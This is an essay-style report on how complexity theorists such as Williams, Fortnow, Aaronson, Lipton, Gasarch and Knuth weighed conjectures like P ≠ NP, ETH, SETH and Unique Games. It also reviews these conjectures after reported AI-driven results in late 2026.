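The class coNEXP is defined like NEXP, except that the checkable evidence is for "no" answers rather than "yes" answers. Williams's argument that the two are probably equal relies on counting. If an algorithm is given the number of compressed formulas of length $n$ that are satisfiable, it can show that one particular formula is unsatisfiable. It guesses that many other formulas, with a satisfying assignment for each, and checks them all. Every formula missing from the list must be unsatisfiable. There are only about $2^n$ inputs of length $n$, so exponential time is enough. The count takes only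 about $n$ bits to write down, and Williams thought a NEXP algorithm might be able to compute it unaided, though nobody had shown how.

Williams gave probabilities of 20% to P = NP, 55% to NEXP = EXP and 80% to NEXP = coNEXP. These are consistent, because each statement implies the next and so can't be more likely than it. They also imply that he thought it more likely that P ≠ NP and NEXP = EXP (35%) than that P = NP (20%).

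The even odds are about small circuits. NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size Boolean formulas can solve. TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of majority gates, which output 1 when at least half their inputs are 1. Such circuits can simulate standard neural networks with a fixed number of layers, at least on inputs of 0s and 1s.

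Fortnow replied within weeks in *NP is Hard* (2018). He considered 20% for P = NP "nearly 20% too high", which puts his own figure close to zero. He accused the doubters of picking out a few surprising results and ignoring the far larger number of theorems that went as expected. He also found 80% for NEXP = coNEXP hard to fathom, because the equality would give every easily described tautology a short proof, for suitable definitions of "easily described" and "short". But he agreed with Williams that TC⁰ might equal NC¹. The only other collapse he would guess was L = NL, which would mean that a computer needs only logarithmic memory to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another.

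Fortnow was also replying to Emanuele Viola, who had just published a post called *I Believe P = NP*. In *Guessing the Truth* (2010), Richard Lipton wrote that P = NP could be true, and Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* names him as an accomplished theorist who publicly advocated agnosticism. A commenter on Fortnow's 2018 post reported that Lipton had since changed his mind, on realizing that any proof of P = NP would also have to prove strong circuit lower bounds.

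### How Williams came to doubt SETH

In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of slides from about 2014, Williams states that he believes SETH is false and that this is a minority opinion. He had been doing research on the expectation that SETH is false since before the hypothesis had a name. He joked that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime. This was a fairly safe prediction, because a proof of SETH would also prove P ≠ NP.

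His doubts began with other NP-complete problems. In Subset Sum, the task is to decide whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target. There are $2^n$ subsets to try, but an algorithm can split the numbers into two halves, list the $2^{n/2}$ sums from each half, sort both lists, and look for one sum from each list that together equal the target. That takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. Williams saw no reason why satisfiability should be special.

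He then spent years trying to refute SETH. In 2003 he tried to turn satisfiability into a search for triangles in a network. He divided the variables into three groups and made a point for each way of setting the variables in a group, about $2^{n/3}$ points per group. A triangle then stands for a complete assignment, and fast matrix multiplication finds triangles quickly. But a line between two points can only test a clause whose variables lie in those two groups, and longer clauses may involve all three. The method worked for problems whose constraints involve only two variables, such as Max-Cut, which solved an open problem from a survey by Gerhard Woeginger.

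A second attempt, in 2010, rewrote formulas as polynomials and evaluated them on all assignments at once. This was much worse than known methods for ordinary satisfiability, but it also worked for circuits with a fixed number of layers that can include gates testing whether the number of true inputs is divisible by some fixed number. The next day Williams proved that polynomial-size circuits of this type cannot solve every problem in NEXP, settling a well-known open question.

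In 2013 Williams looked for a faster algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of finding two lists of 0s and 1s that never have a 1 in the same position. The problem is connected to SETH because satisfiability can be reduced to it. A formula's $n$ variables are split into two halves, and each of the $2^{n/2}$ settings of a half gives a list with a 1 for every clause that the setting fails to satisfy. Two lists from different halves have no 1 in common exactly when the two settings together satisfy every clause. (Two extra positions stop lists from the same half from pairing up.) Comparing all pairs of $N$ lists takes about $N^2$ steps, which here is about $2^n$. An algorithm taking $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would take only about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$, and if it worked for clauses of every length, it would refute SETH. Williams didn't find one, but the same ideas gave him a faster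 algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths.

By the time he spoke to Peterman, it hardly mattered to Williams whether SETH was true, because believing it false gave him good ideas. This makes his disbelief harder to read as a forecast. It was partly a judgement about satisfiability and partly a working habit, which he would have had reason to keep even if he had thought SETH slightly more likely to be true than false.

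None of his reasons counted against ETH. An algorithm that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps is still exponential. The simple improvement for 3-SAT that he described to Peterman is exponential too. It picks a clause and branches on the seven settings the clause allows, which takes about $7^{n/3}$ steps, or $1.91^n$. His slides list the equivalence of ETH and SETH as an open problem. Without a proof that they were equivalent, a theorist could consistently accept ETH and reject SETH. But ETH implies P ≠ NP, so he could not consistently give ETH more than the 80% he gave P ≠ NP.

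### Other views on ETH and SETH

Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, used to remind Williams that its proposers had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. They wanted something more controversial than P ≠ NP, to make people think. The Institute for Advanced Study tutorial abstract similarly compares both hypotheses to Unique Games and points out that they have many consequences whether they are true or false. Counting the refutation of SETH as a failed prediction by its proposers would be unfair.

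Many others used SETH as an assumption. *Waves Hazards and Guesses* (2016), a post on Lipton's blog, cites a paper whose title ends "(unless SETH is false)" as one of the two big recent results in the field. The paper shows that if SETH is true, no algorithm computes edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$. Williams thought such results were one reason to believe SETH, since it made for a convenient worldview in which many textbook algorithms are the best possible. Convenience is weak evidence, though, and a researcher can prove such a theorem without believing SETH.

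Support for ETH was broader. Boaz Barak's blog essay *Truth vs Proof* (2012) describes some constraint problems as "widely believed" to need time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, "or at least" $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$. The algorithm that refuted ETH contradicts the stronger bound but not the weaker one. In 2019 Paul Beame called it plausible that P ≠ NP and SETH is false. In his *CSE 599I Course Notes* (2024), he observed that after more than 50 years the best worst-case algorithms for satisfiability barely improved on brute force, and he still thought it a reasonable conjecture that this reflects the problem's true difficulty.

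Lipton, a clear doubter, pointed out in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014) that even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability might take only $n^{\log n}$ steps. That is slower than any polynomial but vastly faster than exponential, and much faster than any algorithm found since. He added that Aaronson's evidence for P ≠ NP was really evidence for an exponential lower bound. If so, the people it persuaded should have been nearly as confident in ETH as in P ≠ NP.

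### Unique Games divided the field

Theorists disagreed much more openly about the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes time $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for some $\varepsilon$ below 1, far less than exhaustive search. That year, in *Guessing the Truth*, Lipton counted the result as evidence against the conjecture.

The algorithm did not refute the conjecture, because an NP-hardness proof may turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a system of equations of size $n^c$ for a large constant $c$. Running the algorithm on that system would take time $2^{n^{c\varepsilon}}$, which is no improvement for 3-SAT if $c\varepsilon$ is at least 1. But Barak noted that, given the algorithm, constraint problems would come in at least three kinds if the conjecture was true: easy ones, fully exponential ones, and some in between.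 According to the abstract of his 2012 essay, as given in *Proof vs. Truth in Computational Complexity*, there was no consensus on the conjecture, unlike on P versus NP.

The best evidence for the conjecture came in January 2018, when Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of the 2-to-2 Games Theorem. The theorem concerns equations in which fixing one variable leaves two possible values for the other, whereas in a unique game it leaves only one. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which about half the equations can hold together from those in which almost none can. The full conjecture had "nearly all" in place of "about half".

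A commenter on Fortnow's post that February wrote that the paper had moved them from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true". Another, responding to the whole debate, wrote that people had said various things about Unique Games and called for patience. Two blog comments can't show how far the field moved. But Gasarch seems to have been leaning towards the conjecture by January 2026, since he was asking himself how many years a proof would take.

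### 3SUM, APSP and matrix multiplication

For the remaining conjectures, the record from before October 2026 gives mostly a general impression of theorists' confidence. Starting in the 1990s, computational geometers adopted the 3SUM conjecture because it implied that their algorithms for many geometric problems were close to optimal. In *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, Vassilevska Williams gave the usual grounds for suspecting that a problem is hard: it is important, it has a simple classical algorithm, and nobody has made a real improvement for decades. She later co-wrote the paper that refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures.

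Researchers had found slightly faster algorithms for both 3SUM and APSP. For 3SUM, Ryan Williams described methods that divide the sorted list into tiny groups and prepare a table of answers for pairs of groups, so that the search can move a whole group at a time. The fastest version he discussed with Peterman takes about $n^2/(\log n/\log\log n)^{2/3}$ steps. In a more abstract model of computation, linear decision trees, 3SUM takes only about $n^{1.5}$ steps. His own algorithm for APSP beat $n^3$ by a factor larger than any fixed power of $\log n$. Whether this was possible had been an open question for 40 years.

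Neither speed-up on ordinary computers lowered the exponent, so both conjectures survived. A believer could take this as evidence that 2 and 3 were the right exponents. The linear decision tree result gave a reason for doubt, because it ruled out one natural explanation for why 3SUM should need $n^2$ steps. It is hard to tell how theorists weighed this evidence, since they could use a conjecture as an assumption without judging how likely it was to be true.

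The expectation that ω = 2 is even less well documented. Maier called it a long-standing conjecture, but only after OpenAI had announced that ω = 9/4. Later recollections can show that the belief was common, but not how firmly anyone held it.

### Bets and dates

The largest sum anyone staked was on a proof rather than a conjecture. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 100-page manuscript claiming to prove P ≠ NP. After only glancing through it, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the Clay prize if the proof was right. The proof was wrong, so he never had to pay. Nobody put up money on the other side, so the offer has no odds attached, but if the proof had a 1% chance of being correct, the offer's expected cost was $2,000. The offer is not evidence of doubt about P ≠ NP. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak 2012) recalls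 Aaronson's claim that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now be a law of nature, and Barak tended to agree.

Sipser's bet of an ounce of gold and the bets Fenner offered were also on when P versus NP would be settled. Only Vardi is on record as betting on the answer. Lipton and Regan wrote in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) that, despite all the talk of betting on P versus NP, there was little data on the odds for other problems.

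The same post discusses attempts to forecast solution dates from the history of other conjectures. In 2010 *New Scientist* looked at 18 solved conjectures and gave P versus NP a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette tried again in 2012 with 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. They concluded that the data were too sparse and the pace of mathematics too changeable for a meaningful forecast. Under the simplest model they could not reject, every open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year, whatever its age.

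Regan contrasted this with an estimate based only on the problem's age. Someone who comes across a problem at a random moment in its life has a 50% chance of doing so in the middle half. In that case, a problem that is $t$ years old has between $t/3$ and $3t$ years left. P versus NP was 63 years old in 2019, counting from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, which gives even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208.

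Both methods assume that mathematicians will keep working much as before. If each of the nine conjectures in this report's first table had a 1% chance a year of being resolved, we would expect about 0.015 resolutions in two months, but there were eight in October and November 2026.

The table collects the main statements. Where a date is approximate or the statement describes general opinion, it says so.

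| Conjecture | Forecaster | Date | Probability or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Williams | 2018 | 80% true |
| P ≠ NP | Fortnow | 2018 | Close to 100% true |
| P ≠ NP | Viola | 2018 | False |
| P ≠ NP | Lipton | 2010 | P = NP "could be possible" |
| Deolalikar's proof of P ≠ NP | Aaronson | 2010 | Wrong; offered $200,000 if right |
| P versus NP solved by 2024 | *New Scientist* | 2010 | About 50% |
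| ETH | Barak | 2012 | "Widely believed", with a weaker fallback |
| ETH | Lipton | 2014 | Could be false even if P ≠ NP |
| ETH | Williams | 2018 | At most 80%, implied by his figure for P ≠ NP |
| ETH | Gasarch | About 2024 | Widely believed |
| ETH and SETH | Beame | 2024 | Near-brute-force hardness a reasonable conjecture |
| SETH | Williams | About 2014 | False |
| Unique Games | Lipton | 2010 | Counted a new algorithm against it |
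| Unique Games | Barak | 2012 | No consensus |
| Unique Games | Unnamed commenter | 2018 | "Almost certainly true" |
| L = RL | Gasarch | 2019 | "Maybe it's not true!" |
| 3SUM and APSP | General impression | Before October 2026 | Widely used as assumptions |
| ω = 2 | General impression | Recalled in November 2026 | True |

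## Why do most theorists believe P ≠ NP, and why do some doubt it?

Williams put the probability of P ≠ NP at 80% and Fortnow put it close to 100%, although both knew the same theorems. Aaronson argued in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014) that the right figure is more like 99% than 50%. Nobody has a proof, so they disagreed about how to weigh indirect evidence.

### Can there be evidence without a proof?

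Aaronson was answering the physicist Luboš Motl, who was 99.9% sure of the Riemann hypothesis but thought that partial evidence could not exist in discrete mathematics. Motl considered questions about discrete objects so arbitrary that the answer to one is no guide to the next. Aaronson pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are discrete. He also asked about Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Under this conjecture, writing the permanent of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix as the determinant of a larger matrix requires a matrix of exponential size. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 ruled out every polynomial size, so in that case the indirect evidence had favored the correct answer.

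Barak suggested in 2012 that theorists judge such conjectures by Occam's razor, because no experiment could check even a finite claim, such as that no circuit with $2^{100}$ gates solves 3-SAT on 10,000 variables. A theorist imagines the simplest world in which the conjecture is true and the simplest in which it is false, both consistent with everything already proved. If one world is much nicer than the other, it is probably the real one. He thought a conjecture also gains support when people independently confirm its consequences.

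Barak tried this on the Unique Games Conjecture and guessed that it was false. The conjecture appealed to him because, if true, it would divide a whole family of optimization problems neatly into easy and hard cases. But a newer technique, the sum-of-squares method, had just solved all the inputs that researchers had built to defeat earlier algorithms. He found it mind-boggling that hard inputs would be so difficult to find if the problem was really hard. OpenAI's proof showed that his guess was wrong.

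This was one tentative guess about a conjecture that divided the field, so it is weak evidence against the method. But Barak mistakenly took people's failure to find hard inputs as a sign that there were none, and the most familiar argument for P ≠ NP similarly takes the failure to find fast algorithms as a sign that none exist.

### Fifty years without a fast algorithm

People have wanted a fast algorithm for satisfiability since the early 1970s, and some of them would have made a lot of money from one. Aaronson noted in his 2006 post *Reasons to believe* that the best solvers do surprisingly well on some kinds of formulas but fail on others, such as those derived from factoring. Gasarch offered $289 to anyone who could colour a 17-by-17 grid with four colours so that no rectangle had four corners of the same colour. As a satisfiability problem this has only 1,156 variables, and solvers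 reputedly cope with millions, but the standard ones failed. A much more sophisticated solver eventually found a colouring.

Nobody has proved P ≠ NP either, but Aaronson argued in 2006 that this does not cancel out the failure to find an algorithm that would show P = NP. His reason was that proving no algorithm works is much harder than finding one that does, so the missing proof would be less surprising if P ≠ NP than the missing algorithm would be if P = NP.

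Gasarch raised a different doubt in 2019, when he asked whether 50 years is a long time or "just a drop in the mathematical bucket". He compared the state of P versus NP to that of Fermat's Last Theorem in the mid-1600s, more than three centuries before its proof.

The best test of this argument is an accidental one, an unpublished draft that Gasarch wrote in about 2024 and posted on Computational Complexity on 1 November 2026. The draft explained why he believed four hardness conjectures: P ≠ NP, 3SUM, APSP and ETH. His first reason for each was that many people had tried to find a faster algorithm and failed, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". By the time he posted the draft, AI systems had refuted 3SUM, APSP and ETH, while P ≠ NP is still open. The argument from failed effort had therefore supported the wrong side in all three settled cases.

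He took this with good humour, saying that three of his favourite assumptions had "had a bad month" but that he was glad of the proof of Unique Games, which made his record one for four. He suggested weaker conjectures rather than concluding that the problems were easy: that 3SUM needs time of about $n^{1.5}$, that APSP needs about $n^{2.5}$, and that for some $c$ between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. He expected the 3SUM conjecture to last "at least until AI gives an $O(n^{1.499999})$ algorithm". He also welcomed the faster algorithms that now exist for every problem equivalent to 3SUM or APSP.

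The three failures are weaker evidence against P ≠ NP than they may seem. The refuted conjectures ruled out even tiny improvements in the exponent, and the improvement to 3SUM was tiny. P ≠ NP rules out only an enormous improvement, from nearly exponential time to polynomial time. Decades of failed search are better evidence that no large, findable improvement exists than that no improvement exists at all.

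Still, the refutation of ETH should raise anyone's probability for P = NP at least a little. A commenter on Lipton's *A Panel On P vs. NP* (2017) advised anyone hoping for P = NP to try refuting SETH first, since that was much easier and P = NP required it anyway. The commenter found ETH very plausible, but both hypotheses are now known to be false. Suppose somebody was 95% sure of P ≠ NP and 76% sure of ETH, as in an earlier example. P = NP would make ETH false, so the 5% for P = NP was part of the 24% for ETH being false. Learning that ETH is false should raise their probability for P = NP to 5/24, or about 21%. If they had started with 0.1% for P = NP and the same 24%, they would end up at only 0.4%. The change should probably be smaller in both cases, because OpenAI's algorithm is only just faster than exponential, which is less surprising if P ≠ NP.

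### Thousands of problems that stand or fall together

Gasarch found a second reason more convincing. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Neither 3SUM nor APSP has a theorem like that, and he doubted that one was possible.

NP-complete problems come from very different fields. Aaronson's list includes airline scheduling, protein folding, circuit design and winning at Super Mario Bros. People in all these fields have looked for fast algorithms, often without any interest in P versus NP, and a single success would have been enough to prove P = NP. The commenter on Lipton's post added that some researchers had been working on satisfiability without knowing it. For example, a big enough improvement in algorithms for edit distance would also have given a faster algorithm for satisfiability.

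But reductions also make these problems versions of one another, so ten thousand NP-complete problems are not ten thousand independent pieces of evidence. Kenneth Regan, who wrote part of the same post, suggested that NP-complete problems might be "masquerading", with their true difficulty hidden. If one of them is easy, they all are. Their variety does mean that people have attacked the same underlying problem from many directions.

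ETH had some of the same support. Many reductions between NP-complete problems increase the input size by only a constant factor, so a $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm for any problem reached from 3-SAT in this way would have refuted ETH. People had worked on those problems for decades too, yet ETH was false.

Gasarch noticed how much he relied on this argument when he thought about the polynomial hierarchy. He believed that its levels are all different and started to justify this by citing the thousands of problems that are complete for level 42, but then realized that there are none. "Maybe I'm not that confident after all", he wrote. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak had a similar worry about cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on typical inputs. The evidence for that kind of hardness is mostly that people tried to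 solve such problems and failed, and there is no central problem that almost everything else reduces to.

### The invisible fence

Aaronson's main argument for P ≠ NP is that known algorithms and hardness results come close to implying P = NP but never do. In Set Cover, the input is a collection of sets, and the task is to choose as few of them as possible while still covering all $n$ elements. A simple greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the set that covers the most uncovered elements. It never needs more than about $\ln n$ times the smallest possible number of sets, or about seven times for 1,000 elements. Theorists later proved that getting within a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$, which stops just short of the factor the greedy algorithm achieves. If they had proved the same for $\ln n$ itself, the greedy algorithm would have solved an NP-complete problem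 and P would equal NP.

Satisfiability has a similar threshold. A random assignment has a 1/8 chance of making all three literals false in a clause with three different variables, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved that even when a formula is fully satisfiable, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies a fixed fraction above 7/8, such as 0.88.

Aaronson compared this boundary to an invisible electric fence. Algorithms approach it from one side and hardness results from the other, and in dozens of cases they meet without crossing. A crossing in any of these cases would have disproved the conjecture, and he saw no reason why they should all stop at the boundary if P = NP.

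He found the same pattern in running times. With Dana Moshkovitz and Russell Impagliazzo, he had studied games in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating. Their algorithm estimates the best possible score in a game of size $N$ in time $N^{O(\log N)}$. They also proved that a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables can be turned into a game of size about $2^{\sqrt n}$. Putting the two together solves 3-SAT in time

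$$\left(2^{\sqrt n}\right)^{O(\sqrt n)} = 2^{O(n)},$$

which is no better than trying every assignment. If the reduction had produced games of size $2^{n^{1/3}}$, the result would have been an algorithm taking about $2^{n^{2/3}}$ steps. The two proofs have nothing to do with each other, yet they fit together in a way that gives no improvement. Aaronson concluded that 3-SAT probably does need time $c^n$ for some constant $c > 1$.

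That is ETH, which is false. Lipton and Regan had already complained in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* that ETH was what his evidence really supported. But the algorithm that refuted ETH still takes far longer than $2^{n^{2/3}}$. A lower bound of $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$, which is still open, would explain the near misses almost as well as $c^n$ did. The near misses were therefore good evidence for the rough size of the exponent, but not for its exact form.

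OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has extended the fence between problems in P and NP-hard problems. In 2014 Aaronson listed Unique Games among the few problems that nobody had managed to place on either side. Barak's essay describes a theorem by Prasad Raghavendra that links Unique Games to semidefinite programming. The theorem covers constraint satisfaction problems, where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of some fixed type as possible. Every such problem has a threshold that semidefinite programming can approach in polynomial time, and the proof of Unique Games implies that doing any better is NP-hard.

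But Raghavendra's theorem also weakens Aaronson's argument. Its proof turns an input on which semidefinite programming does badly into a hardness result. The hardness result therefore has to match the algorithm's performance whether or not P equals NP, so for these problems P ≠ NP isn't needed to explain the match. The failure to find a better algorithm still needs explaining, but that is the argument from failed search again.

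Regan suggested that the fence might be like the ones that keep dogs in a yard, which feel solid to the dogs. The near misses all involve algorithms and reductions that people could discover. If P = NP but every fast algorithm for satisfiability is too complicated for anyone to think of, nobody should expect to find one by accident.

### What would follow if P = NP?

Many theorists also find the consequences of P = NP hard to believe. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* quotes a 1956 letter from Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel thought that with a fast enough method, machines could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions. Aaronson explains why in *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, so deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ bits is a problem in NP. If P = NP, a program could find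 the proof in time polynomial in its length.

A reader named Vadim calculated how long a search would take if the only method were to try every possible text. With 100 symbols, there are $10^{4000}$ possible texts of 2,000 characters (about one page). A billion computers, each checking a million texts per second, would need $10^{3985}$ seconds to check them all.

However, a surprising consequence can still be true. Lipton (2012), in *Why We Lose Sleep Some Nights*, wrote that much of computer science theory would disappear if P = NP, including one of his own best-known theorems. Losing that work would be painful, but that isn't evidence that P ≠ NP.

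The consequences of P = NP have also come to seem less strange. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. Machines that find proofs no longer sound absurd, though a method that always works would still be extraordinary. When asked how human mathematicians find proofs, Aaronson answered that they use analogies and layers of abstraction, which succeed for particular theorems. Nobody has a general procedure in their head, or they could use it to factor huge numbers. AI systems can likewise prove particular theorems without a general procedure.

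P = NP might also have no practical consequences, because an algorithm's running time can be polynomial and still enormous. Aaronson thought that even an algorithm taking $n^{1000000}$ steps would change the world, since the only remaining obstacle would be an arbitrary-looking exponent. Gasarch recalled a story in Fortnow's book on P versus NP, in which people use a very slow algorithm to search for a better one and repeat the search until they have a fast one. But with Aaronson's exponent, even a two-bit input would take $2^{1000000}$ steps, so nobody could run the first search.

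### Knuth's unknowable algorithm

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, believes that P = NP and that this will make no practical difference. He gave his reasons in InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth* in 2014, and admitted that some of them were naive. He found it hard to believe that P ≠ NP when so many brilliant people had failed to discover why. He also argued that so many algorithms take $n^M$ steps, where $M$ is finite but incredibly large, that he could hardly believe all of them fail on satisfiability.

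Neither reason is strong. In the comments on his survey of P versus NP, Aaronson warned that it is usually a bad idea to guess that an algorithm exists just because it is hard to rule one out, though he allowed a few exceptions, such as Grover's quantum search algorithm. Knuth's appeal to large numbers would also suggest polynomial-time algorithms for problems that have none. For example, theorists have proved that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to an $n$-by-$n$ board, takes exponential time, so none of Knuth's countless algorithms can solve that problem, however large $M$ is.

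The deciding factor for Knuth was a theorem about networks by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour. A minor of a network is what remains after deleting some points or links, or shrinking some links to single points. Some classes of networks contain all the minors of their members, such as the networks that can be drawn on paper without any links crossing, because deleting or shrinking parts of such a drawing never creates a crossing. Robertson and Seymour proved that for every such class, a network belongs exactly when it contains none of the minors on some finite list. Checking a network for any one minor takes polynomial time, so every such class has a polynomial-time test. But for most classes nobody knows the list, so nobody can write down the test that the theorem proves exists.

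Gasarch joked that he was once 200% sure of P ≠ NP but is now only 100% sure, because the theorem makes him, too, wonder whether some very hard mathematics might suddenly put satisfiability in P.

Knuth suspects that satisfiability is a case like this. "It's probably true that P equals NP, but we will never know why," he said in an interview quoted in Automathon's *Knuth on P v NP, god(s)*. He distinguishes whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists from whether anybody could write it down.

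An idea that Levin published in 1973, now called universal search, complicates this distinction. It is a program that anyone can write today, and if P = NP, it already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. It works as follows:

1. List all possible programs in some fixed order as $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on.
2. Work in rounds. In round $k$, run $p_1$ on the formula for $2^{k-1}$ steps, $p_2$ for $2^{k-2}$ steps, and so on down to $p_k$ for one step, starting each program afresh.
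3. Whenever a program prints an assignment, check it against the formula, and count the check as part of that program's steps.
4. Stop as soon as an assignment satisfies every clause.

Most of these programs are nonsense, but the check in step 3 stops them from causing a wrong answer. They only waste time, and we can calculate how much.

Round $k$ takes fewer than $2^k$ steps, so the first $k$ rounds together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. Suppose that program $p_i$ can find a satisfying assignment and have it checked in $T$ steps. It succeeds in the first round where its allowance, $2^{k-i}$, is at least $T$. Because the allowance doubles each round, it is then still less than $2T$. The total number of steps is therefore less than

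$$2^{k+1} = 2 \cdot 2^i \cdot 2^{k-i} < 4 \cdot 2^i \cdot T.$$

The factor $4 \cdot 2^i$ depends on the program's position in the list, not on the formula. Apart from the overhead of simulating one program inside another, universal search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than any other method of finding satisfying assignments, including methods nobody has discovered.

If P = NP, some program decides in polynomial time whether a formula is satisfiable. A second program can use it to find a satisfying assignment. The second program sets the first variable to true and tests whether the rest can still be satisfied. If not, it changes the variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable. This takes one test per variable, so the second program also runs in polynomial time. It is one of the programs that universal search runs, so universal search takes polynomial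 time too.

The constant factor makes this useless in practice. It would be about $4 \times 10^{301}$ even if the right program were only the thousandth in the list, and any program that does something interesting would come much later.

So if P = NP, people can already write down a program that finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, though they might never know that it is polynomial. Knuth's position still holds for formulas that have no satisfying assignment. Universal search runs forever on those, because no candidate ever passes the check. To make the program stop and answer "no", somebody needs a bound on the running time, and Knuth suspects that nobody will ever know even an upper bound on $M$.

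This shows that Knuth's view is coherent and that failed searches and near misses hardly count against it, but it isn't evidence that P = NP. The drawback is that hardly anything except a proof of P ≠ NP could count against the view. Gasarch thought that Knuth might be right, but that his idea would be hard to make precise.

### Viola and the surplus of algorithms

Emanuele Viola decided that P = NP "after worrying about it for half his life", according to Theory of Computing's *About the Author*. Fortnow's *NP is Hard* summarizes Viola's argument before replying to it. Viola argues that complexity theory has had surprises before, so the conventional wisdom about P versus NP could be wrong too. He also points out that researchers have found many more significant algorithms than lower bounds.

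Besides accusing Viola of selecting his examples, Fortnow argued that all the major surprises came in the first two decades after the P versus NP problem appeared. Some proofs since the early 1990s had been surprising, such as the proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can recognize prime numbers, but people had already expected the theorems to be true. This argument was reasonable in 2018, but it no longer holds after the refutation of ETH in October 2026, because that result was itself a surprise.

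Fortnow has a better explanation for the shortage of lower bounds, which is that they are so much harder to prove. In June 2026 he gave an example from Gasarch. Any network has an associated list of numbers called eigenvalues. Suppose somebody proposes that a network contains $k$ points that are all linked to each other whenever two eigenvalues at prime-numbered places in the list differ by more than $1/k$. This nonsensical test doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with every other fast procedure, including those with no apparent connection to the problem. Lower bounds would therefore be scarce whether or not P equals NP, so their scarcity is weak evidence either way.

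The surprising algorithms are real evidence that theorists underestimate what fast programs can do, and they are largely why Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance. Fortnow replied in 2018 that nobody had found a non-trivial algorithm for the most general NP problems, such as deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't change this much. The usual way to turn a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate, so if a circuit has many more gates than inputs, trying every input is still faster.

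### Lipton's case for an open mind

At the end of a 2017 panel on P versus NP held by students at Georgia Tech, the moderator asked the panellists what they really believed. Fortnow, Aaronson, Williams and Dylan McKay all said P ≠ NP. Lipton said P = NP and called himself the "sole fool". Everyone agreed that theorists know very little about what computers can and cannot do, and Williams compared them to cave people banging rocks together to see what happens.

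Lipton worries less about which side is right than about everybody guessing the same way. Few people then work on the other possibility, and nobody funds them, because everyone "knows" it would be a waste of time. In *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* he gives the example of Karol Borsuk's conjecture that any bounded shape in $d$ dimensions can be cut into $d+1$ pieces of smaller diameter. Many leading mathematicians worked on it and confirmed important special cases. After 60 years Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that some shapes need at least $c^{\sqrt d}$ pieces, for a constant $c > 1$, which is exponentially more than the special cases had suggested.

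Aaronson agreed that people who doubt a consensus are sometimes right, but said science would be impossible if they were right more than occasionally. He didn't want belief in P = NP to die out. He hoped the doubters would balance people who think P ≠ NP is so obvious that trying to prove it is pointless.

Theorists can also be too open-minded about conjectures. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, named the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture as problems where it was unclear which way to guess. One commenter replied that no expert doubted either conjecture, though another thought a few doubted the Riemann hypothesis.

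The best argument against P = NP may be one that Lipton himself publicized in *P=NP*, a blog post subtitled "Perhaps I Change My Mind". It shows that if P = NP, some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size. There are far more functions on $n$ bits than there are small circuits, so some functions need circuits of exponential size. An algorithm could compute one of them by searching for the first such function in a fixed order. To check each candidate, it would have to verify that every small circuit fails to compute the function, which involves nested statements of the form "for every circuit there is an input". If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy collapses, and a scaled-up version of the same collapse lets an ordinary exponential-time algorithm find and compute the function.

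That would be a far stronger lower bound for such problems than anyone has proved, so a proof of P = NP would have to achieve what believers in P ≠ NP have failed to do for decades. A comment on Fortnow's 2018 post added that no proposed strategy for proving P = NP seems to take this into account. The argument makes a proof of P = NP look much harder to find, but it is weaker evidence against P = NP itself, because most theorists believe in such circuit lower bounds anyway.

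### Vardi on leaning on assumptions

Moshe Vardi criticized how theorists present their conjectures, warning in a 2016 letter in *Communications of the ACM* of the "moral hazard" of complexity assumptions. According to Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Vardi accepted that theorists have to work with assumptions but objected to the press overselling the results, for example by reporting that nobody could improve on the standard method for edit distance, when this depended on SETH.

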